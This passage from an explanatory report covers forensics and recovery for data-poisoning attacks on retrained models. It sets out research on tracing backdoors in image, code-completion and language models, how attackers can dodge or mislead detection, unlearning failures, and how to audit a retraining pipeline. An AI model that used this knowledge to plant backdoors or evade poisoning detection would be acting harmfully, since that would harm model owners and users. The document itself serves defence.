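| Wenger Face portraits | 762 | Backdoor triggered by glasses | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| EMBER programs | 600,000 | Backdoor, correct labels | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

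The poisoned records that the method missed seem to have done little harm. In the test with glasses, removing only those records reduced the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of poisoned records chosen at random reduced it by 1.02%.

Shan and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew how the method worked. One attacker added harmless records designed to fill the gap between the poisoned and clean clusters. This lowered precision on the VGGFace portraits from 99.8% to 94.1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

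The same procedure can show that an error was not due to poisoning. Making the model forget any large group of records tends to change an ordinary mistake, so the first round finds no cluster to discard. In tests on ordinary mistakes and evasion attacks, the method never wrongly identified poisoning as the cause.

### When poison doesn't form a cluster

Shan and colleagues' method did much worse on models that complete code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) added 20 poisoned files to 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for one of the eight attacks. Across three types of security flaw, the method missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. In one test it found about seven of the 20 and wrongly flagged 163 clean files. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code is designed to look ordinary, so it doesn't form a separate cluster. The poison was also far rarer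 than in the image tests with wrong labels, where it made up 10% of the data.

The researchers' own tool, CodeTracer, starts from the unsafe code that the model produced. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, a search finds the 500 training files with the most similar functions, and the language model then judges each file. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files and cost about $0.33 per unsafe completion. But in the test where the older method wrongly flagged 163 clean files, CodeTracer still wrongly flagged 40, about twice the number of poisoned files. An investigator would have to check each flagged file before accusing its author.

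CodeTracer works because the unsafe output resembles the poison. A spam filter outputs only a label, so investigators would have to search for training messages that resemble the invoice. That search could fail if the poison caused the filter to associate something inconspicuous, such as a phrase in the footer, with legitimate mail.

Once investigators have a list of suspect records, they can use provenance data to link those records to an account, a supplier or a pipeline step. In federated learning, participants train on their own data and share only changes to the model, so there is no central dataset to search. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore traces an error to participants instead of records.

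An attacker can also try to frame someone. Shan and colleagues warn that a carefully designed error could make their method blame an innocent supplier, and Gao and colleagues warn about fake error reports. Both recommend that a person review the evidence.

### Estimating the influence of one record

Another approach is to estimate what would happen to the error if a particular record had not been in the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to do this for modern models without retraining them. For a record r and a suspicious output t, removing r changes the loss on t by approximately:

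change in loss ≈ (1/n) × gₜ · (H⁻¹ gᵣ)

- n is the number of training records.
- gₜ is the gradient of the loss on the suspicious output, with one entry per weight.
- gᵣ is the gradient of the loss on the training record.
- H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights move. Multiplying gᵣ by its inverse, H⁻¹, estimates how far and in which direction removing r would shift the weights, apart from the factor 1/n.

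For the invoice, the investigators would calculate the loss on t for the filter's wrong answer, "legitimate". A positive result for a record means removing it would make the filter less confident in that answer, so the investigators would most suspect the records with the highest values.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate this assumption. The Hessian is also too large to compute for a big model. With eight billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. Even on a small CIFAR-10 model, Shan and colleagues found that influence estimates had precision and recall below 69% for a simple backdoor. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

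### Tests on language models

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence estimates were little better than chance at identifying poisoned records. They planted backdoors in three language models with seven or eight billion weights, using fine-tuning data that was 5% poisoned. Only three to five of the 100 records with the highest influence estimates were poisoned, and a random selection would contain about five.

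RepT compares the model's internal representations instead of its weights. For each record, it combines the representation at the end of the prompt with the change that would make the recorded reply more likely, then looks for records that resemble the bad output. Almost all of the 100 records it ranked highest were poisoned. Each test used poison designed to teach one specific behaviour, which may have made the poisoned records easier to match than those from a more varied attack.

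Simpler poison in smaller models may be easier to find. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes attacks that teach a summarisation model to write negative summaries of positive documents. The poisoned examples contradict the rest of the data so strongly that they get unusually high influence scores. Scoring the training data for a model with 400 million weights took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

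In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradient comparisons fast enough for large datasets by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the model. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors. They tested the method on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, comparing the gradients of the harmful outputs with those of insecure and secure code examples. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. These scores can help investigators decide where to look first, but they are weak evidence against any one record.

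A record can also have a high influence score without containing the behaviour being traced. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without examples of particular facts and grammatical constructions. High-scoring records were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or construction. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing or reweighting data.

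Clean records can contribute to a backdoor too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task. The clean examples helped the model learn that the trigger was what mattered. Making the model forget clean records could then weaken the attack, and Shan and colleagues' test would fail to clear those records. The most direct check is to retrain without the suspect records and see whether the error disappears.

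### Rollback and retraining

The fastest repair is rollback, restoring an older model from the registry. This works only if the older model predates the poison, and it loses whatever newer models learned from clean data. The provider must also pause the nightly run, or a new filter trained on the same poisoned window could replace the restored one by morning. If the attack changed sender histories in the feature store, the provider must also correct them, because the restored filter reads the current values.

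Retraining from scratch keeps the recent honest data, but it works reliably only if investigators have found enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any unidentified poison can plant the backdoor again. The lowest recall in Shan and colleagues' main tests was 96.8%. At that rate, if the window held 7,000 poisoned messages, investigators would miss 224. The missed messages might be the least effective ones, as in the test with glasses, but the provider couldn't assume so.

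Removing everything from a suspect source is safer. If 200 hijacked accounts sent the false reports, the provider can drop all reports from those accounts, including honest ones by their real owners. The provider should then test the new filter on the invoice and on variations of it.

### Machine unlearning

A spam filter can be retrained overnight, but retraining a large language model may take months. Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular records from a finished model with much less computation than retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights. No method removed every type of poison, even with a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10% of the original training computation.

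Some methods partly repaired the damage. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures had lowered the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But this method usually failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy looked good. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the poisoned records, helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. In the test with 1,250 poisoned pictures, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing.

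Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both on simpler models. Poisoned records move the weights further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing the change takes more training than the budget allows. They also move the weights in directions that clean records hardly affect, which could help explain why some backdoors survive clean updates.

A provider could easily mistake a failed repair for a successful one. Most of the eight methods did well on the usual check, which looks for signs in the model that a deleted record was used in training. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a stricter check. They added faint random noise to some training records, later looked for traces of that noise in the model, and found that all eight methods had left some.

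Other studies report better results for particular attacks. Schoepf and Foster improved one of the eight methods, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the poison. Their version works from a partial list of poisoned records and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses influence estimates to find the poison before unlearning it. These results are consistent with the finding that no method tested by Pawelczyk and colleagues works against every attack. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success varied considerably with the type of attack and the setting, even when the model's owner had identified the poison.

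### A recovery with seven days of mail

Suppose the customer reports the invoice on the morning of day 21. Account records show that the false reports began on day 1 and have continued since. The provider keeps every filter but deletes mail after seven days, so it still has the mail from days 14 to 20.

| Filter | Training mail | Condition | Can the provider rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 0 | Days −6 to 0 | Predates this attack | No, but it can restore the saved copy |
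| Nights 1 to 13 | Days −5 to 13 | Suspect | No, all the mail is gone |
| Nights 14 to 19 | Days 8 to 19 | Suspect | No, each filter's window is missing at least one day |
| Night 20 | Days 14 to 20 | Suspect | Yes, with or without the suspect reports |

The provider can immediately restore the filter from night 0. That filter learned from mail that is now three to four weeks old, so it will miss some newer spam. Meanwhile, engineers can remove the suspect accounts' reports from days 14 to 20 and train a replacement. If they can't identify the poison but can block its source from day 21, they can keep the old filter until night 27, when the seven-day window will contain only mail received after the block.

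A warm start would complicate this, because the weights from every night since night 1 would be suspect. The engineers would have to retrain from the night 0 weights or from scratch.

Without the account records, the provider could estimate when the attack began by running the invoice through its saved filters. Steady poisoning takes seven nights to reach its full level in the window, so the error may first appear up to six nights after the poisoning starts. The provider should therefore restore a filter at least seven nights older than the first one that delivers the invoice.

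The missing mail limits the investigation more than the repair. Investigators can't examine the poison from the first 13 days, and they can't repeat the training of 19 of the 20 suspect filters to check whether someone also tampered with those runs. If the attack had stopped after day 10, no poisoned mail would remain. The saved filters from nights 1 to 16 might still show the error, but investigators couldn't trace it to particular messages. Hughes and colleagues note that attackers can cause the same problem on purpose by deleting the poisoned data after training.

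To rebuild every suspect filter, the provider would need to keep mail for:

days since the attack began + window length − 1 = 20 + 7 − 1 = 26 days

### Keeping evidence and deleting private mail

Keeping 26 days of mail instead of seven would nearly quadruple the number of private messages in the archive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that, under strict interpretations, this right also covers models trained on the data.

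Under such an interpretation, even rollback could be a problem. If a customer whose mail helped train the night 0 filter had requested erasure on day 10, restoring that filter would bring the mail's influence back into use. The provider couldn't retrain the filter without that customer's messages, because it has also deleted the rest of the mail from that window.

One compromise is to delete the text of each message after seven days but keep its label, arrival time, hash and reporting account for a month. Investigators could then see which accounts acted together and use the hash to check a customer's saved copy of a message. These records are still personal data, so the provider would need a reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

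The provider can also suspend deletion when it suspects an attack and give only the investigators access to the saved mail. If it did this on the morning of day 21, it would preserve the mail from days 14 to 20, but the messages from the first 13 days of the attack would already have been deleted.

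## Carrying out an audit of a retraining pipeline

The mail provider's engineers discovered the missing mail only while recovering from an attack. An audit can find such gaps earlier. The table sets out an audit in six steps. The auditor can be an employee of the provider, but not someone who works on the pipeline.

| Step | Evidence requested | Pass condition | Failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
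| 1. List sources and writers | Permission settings and write logs from every system | Every account that can write has a named owner and a current need | A hijacked account with a legitimate owner |
| 2. Trace a deployed filter | The file on a mail server and the records linking it to raw messages | The team can produce the message and click behind every sampled record | Changes to a few records outside the sample |
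| 3. Recompute hashes and features | Raw messages, reviewed code, saved features and published roots | Roots match exactly, and features match within a tolerance set beforehand | Poison already in the mail when it arrived |
| 4. Compare the data used with the data approved | Lists of the approved records and of those used in training | There are no unexplained additions, omissions or changed labels | Poison that the approval rules allow |
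| 5. Insert marked records | Alerts, rejections and staff responses | Each check stops the records meant for it and accepts ordinary ones | An attack unlike the test |
| 6. Rehearse a rollback | The recovery plan, a saved filter and the time each action took | The old filter is running within the target time, and the nightly job can't replace it | Poison older than the restored filter |

### From the mail server back to the mail

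The auditor first collects the permission settings from the systems themselves, because the team's diagram may be out of date. Many people can change some part of a pipeline. Zhang and colleagues divide the work among eight roles, including data engineers, software engineers and a specialist in operational security. The auditor also lists automated jobs, the developers of installed packages, and customers, whose mail and clicks become training data.

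The auditor then compares the accounts that can write to each store with those that did so in the past three months. If 40 accounts can change the label table and only 12 did, the provider can probably remove access from most of the other 28. A change by an account that isn't on the list of those with write access is more serious, because either the list is incomplete or someone has altered the permissions.

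For the second step, the auditor chooses a filter by reading the hash of the file loaded on a randomly chosen mail server. Starting from the registry would miss a server running a different file from the one registered. The auditor traces the hash to the registry entry, then to the training run, the features and the window of mail. From that window, the auditor picks 59 records at random and asks for the original message, arrival time and click behind each. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected record if a fault affects one record in 20, but only a 6% chance if it affects one in 1,000.

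The auditor also works in the other direction, picking messages from the mail servers' delivery logs and checking that each one reached the training data or that the pipeline recorded a reason for leaving it out. Unlike the Merkle tree, this check can reveal messages that the collection program dropped before computing any hashes.

If the provider deletes mail after seven days, the auditor can fully trace only last night's filter. The pipeline's staff would then know in advance which filter the auditor will choose, so the audit should start without notice. The provider should also suspend deletion until the audit ends.

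### Recomputing and comparing

The auditor repeats the calculations on a separate computer with a clean copy of the reviewed code. The auditor hashes the whole window, which is quick, and compares the result with the root in the public log, not with the provider's own copy. Feature extraction takes longer, so the auditor may repeat it only for the sampled records, but checking minimums, maximums and medians requires the whole window. The auditor should set the tolerance for rounding differences before seeing any results, so that it isn't widened until everything passes. Repeating that night's training as well would test whether the training job used this data.

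The fourth step requires a definition of approved data. Nobody at the provider approves messages one at a time, so the approved data is whatever passed the provider's rules, such as a limit of five reports per account per day. The list of records that passed needs a reliable timestamp showing that it was written before training. Otherwise, an intruder could have written the list afterwards to match the data used in training.

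The auditor matches the two lists message by message and counts additions, omissions and changed labels separately. Comparing only the totals would miss an intruder who replaced 300 messages with 300 others, because both lists would still contain seven million. The auditor also needs the history of changes to the rules, because the lists can match perfectly even when a rule is bad. For example, if someone raised the limit from five reports to 500 last month, the data would comply with the new limit.

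Software can make these comparisons every night before a filter is released. The other steps need people, and the provider might carry them out every few months.

### Marked records

Poisoned data that arrives as ordinary mail passes all of these comparisons. To test the checks that might stop it, the auditor inserts marked records. These are harmless and look ordinary to the pipeline's staff and software, but the auditor can recognise them later. For the spam filter, they could be messages containing an invented word, sent between test accounts.

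Before the test, the auditor lists every marked record, the check it is meant for and the expected response. Publishing a hash of the list prevents anyone from adjusting it afterwards. A few senior staff know about the test, but those who handle alerts do not. The batches might look like this:

| Marked records | How they enter | What should respond |
|---|---|---|
| 20 records with a negative number of links | The auditor adds them to the night's batch | Data validation |
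| 200 spam reports in a day from one test account | The "report spam" button | The limit per account |
| 20 test messages with wrong labels | The auditor adds them to the reviewers' daily sample | The reviewers |
| One test message altered after the nightly hash | The auditor edits a copy of the archive | The hash check before training |

The test in the last row is based on CISA's recommendation that organisations verify their data store's certificate whenever a training run uses it, abort the run if the check fails, and then audit the whole database. A team may have configured this check but never seen it stop a run.

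Each batch has to enter just before the check it is meant to test. If the account limit blocked every marked message, the auditor would learn nothing about the later checks. The auditor also inserts ordinary messages for comparison, since a check that rejected everything would also stop all the marked messages.

Small batches give imprecise results. If a check stops all 20 marked records, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, because a check with that rate would stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

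To test the release gate, the auditor can train a separate copy of the filter on data that links the invented word with the label "legitimate". If the copy learns the link and the gate approves it, the gate would probably also miss a real backdoor of that type. The provider must never deploy this copy. Marked messages in the live pipeline also pose a risk, because the nightly filter learns from any that get through. Using an invented word limits the effect on customers' mail, and the provider can delete the messages and retrain afterwards.

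Kaspersky similarly exposed two weaknesses, one by uploading harmless files to VirusTotal and the other by simulating the poisoning of its own mail filter. Reading the companies' written procedures would probably not have revealed either one.

### Rehearsing a rollback

In the last step, the auditor can reuse the marked records by telling the team to treat the test accounts as attackers. The team has to find everything those accounts contributed, pause the nightly run and restore a version of the filter from before the test. It then trains a replacement without the accounts' data. The auditor times each action, checks the restored file's hash against the log and compares the team's findings with the sealed list.

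The team should rehearse loading the old filter on only a few mail servers, because it will miss newer spam. The rehearsal may still reveal practical problems, such as the old filter needing a feature that the store no longer computes.

### Official advice and law

Several official texts cover parts of this audit, but most are advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages US federal agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators to review the guidance that CISA wrote with the NSA and other partners. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks and defences is also voluntary. An auditor can use it to choose which attacks the marked records should imitate.

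*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a voluntary standard from ETSI, a European standards body, but customers can require it in contracts. It distinguishes requirements, which a company must meet to conform, from recommendations. ETSI adopted the current version in December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its Articles 10 and 15 cover only systems it classes as high-risk. A model that screens job applicants would normally qualify, while an ordinary spam filter probably would not. The table compares these articles with the CISA guidance and the ETSI standard.

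| Audit step | CISA | ETSI | AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources and writers | Reliable sources and access controls | Inventory of assets and their connections | Origin of the data |
| Tracing | Signed, append-only record of data changes | Audit trail; address and time of public data recommended | No specific method |
| Recomputing | Hashes of stored and transmitted data | Hashes of model components supplied to others | No specific method |
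| Used and approved data | Checks whenever new data or user feedback enters the model | Repeated checks when a model learns from feedback | Suitable practices for labelling, cleaning and updating |
| Testing the checks | Adversarial testing | Security testing; independent testers recommended | Measures to detect data poisoning, where appropriate |
| Recovery | Planning for incidents | Tested recovery plan; ability to restore a known good state recommended | Measures to respond to poisoning, where appropriate |

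None of the three specifically mentions inserting marked records. Some of CISA's advice also fits poorly with the evidence on retraining. CISA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack, but Boiling Frog attacks are gradual by design. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which barely helped in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. Finally, it recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a mail provider can't ask this of every customer whose clicks become training data.

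According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026, providers must also examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate these feedback loops or reduce the risk as far as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a cause of data shifts that requires no attacker, but in a retraining pipeline an attacker can exploit one. If a poisoned spam filter delivers a scam and customers reply to it, their replies create more "legitimate" labels for the next filter.

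### When the EU rules apply

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Most systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly. Retraining the same design on new data might not count as such a change, so an older pipeline could keep releasing new models without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

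The amendment also lets some companies satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. An auditor may therefore receive evidence prepared for that law instead.

Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Following ETSI's standard does not yet give companies this presumption. Auditors must therefore still judge for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

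### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some whose models change after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get such changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan that contains the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The methods cover data management, retraining, performance tests and updates. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

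The FDA issued a newer final version of the guidance in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must still obey medical device law. An authorised plan gives an auditor a fixed standard for checking each retrained model, but a model can meet every requirement of the plan and still have been trained on poisoned data.

### How much of this happens in practice

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools such as audit logs, provenance records and automatic release rules. Many studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings. The tools usually covered one part of the process and rarely linked warnings from a live model to its training history and the people responsible for it.

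The selection involved a lot of judgement. The two reviewers who screened the full texts at first agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement), and they settled their differences by discussion. Because the review covers published research, it can't show what share of companies keep the records an auditor needs.

The figures on release checks in Google's pipelines and on signed models at Hugging Face are only indirect evidence of whether a company could trace a deployed model back to its raw data, and both predate the newer signing tools.

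### Paperwork and tests

Auditors who mainly ask for documents reward companies for writing them. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no check that robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A provider could pass that check with a report showing that its filter did badly. The malicious Red Hat packages also had valid provenance records.

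A marked-record test is harder to pass with paperwork alone because the pipeline's checks either respond to the records or they don't. But a team can learn to recognise the test accounts, or adjust its checks to catch last year's test and little else, so auditors should vary the accounts and patterns each time. The test also can't show what happened in the pipeline before it was run. ETSI requires developers to document the origin of public training data because they are likely to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. Investigators would need that documentation even if the pipeline had passed every marked-record test.

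A sensible rule is to give credit for a document only after using it to find a message, repeat a calculation or restore a filter. If time is short, the auditor could trace fewer records but should keep the marked-record test, because it is the only one of the six steps that directly tests the defences against contributors, who were behind the confirmed attacks.
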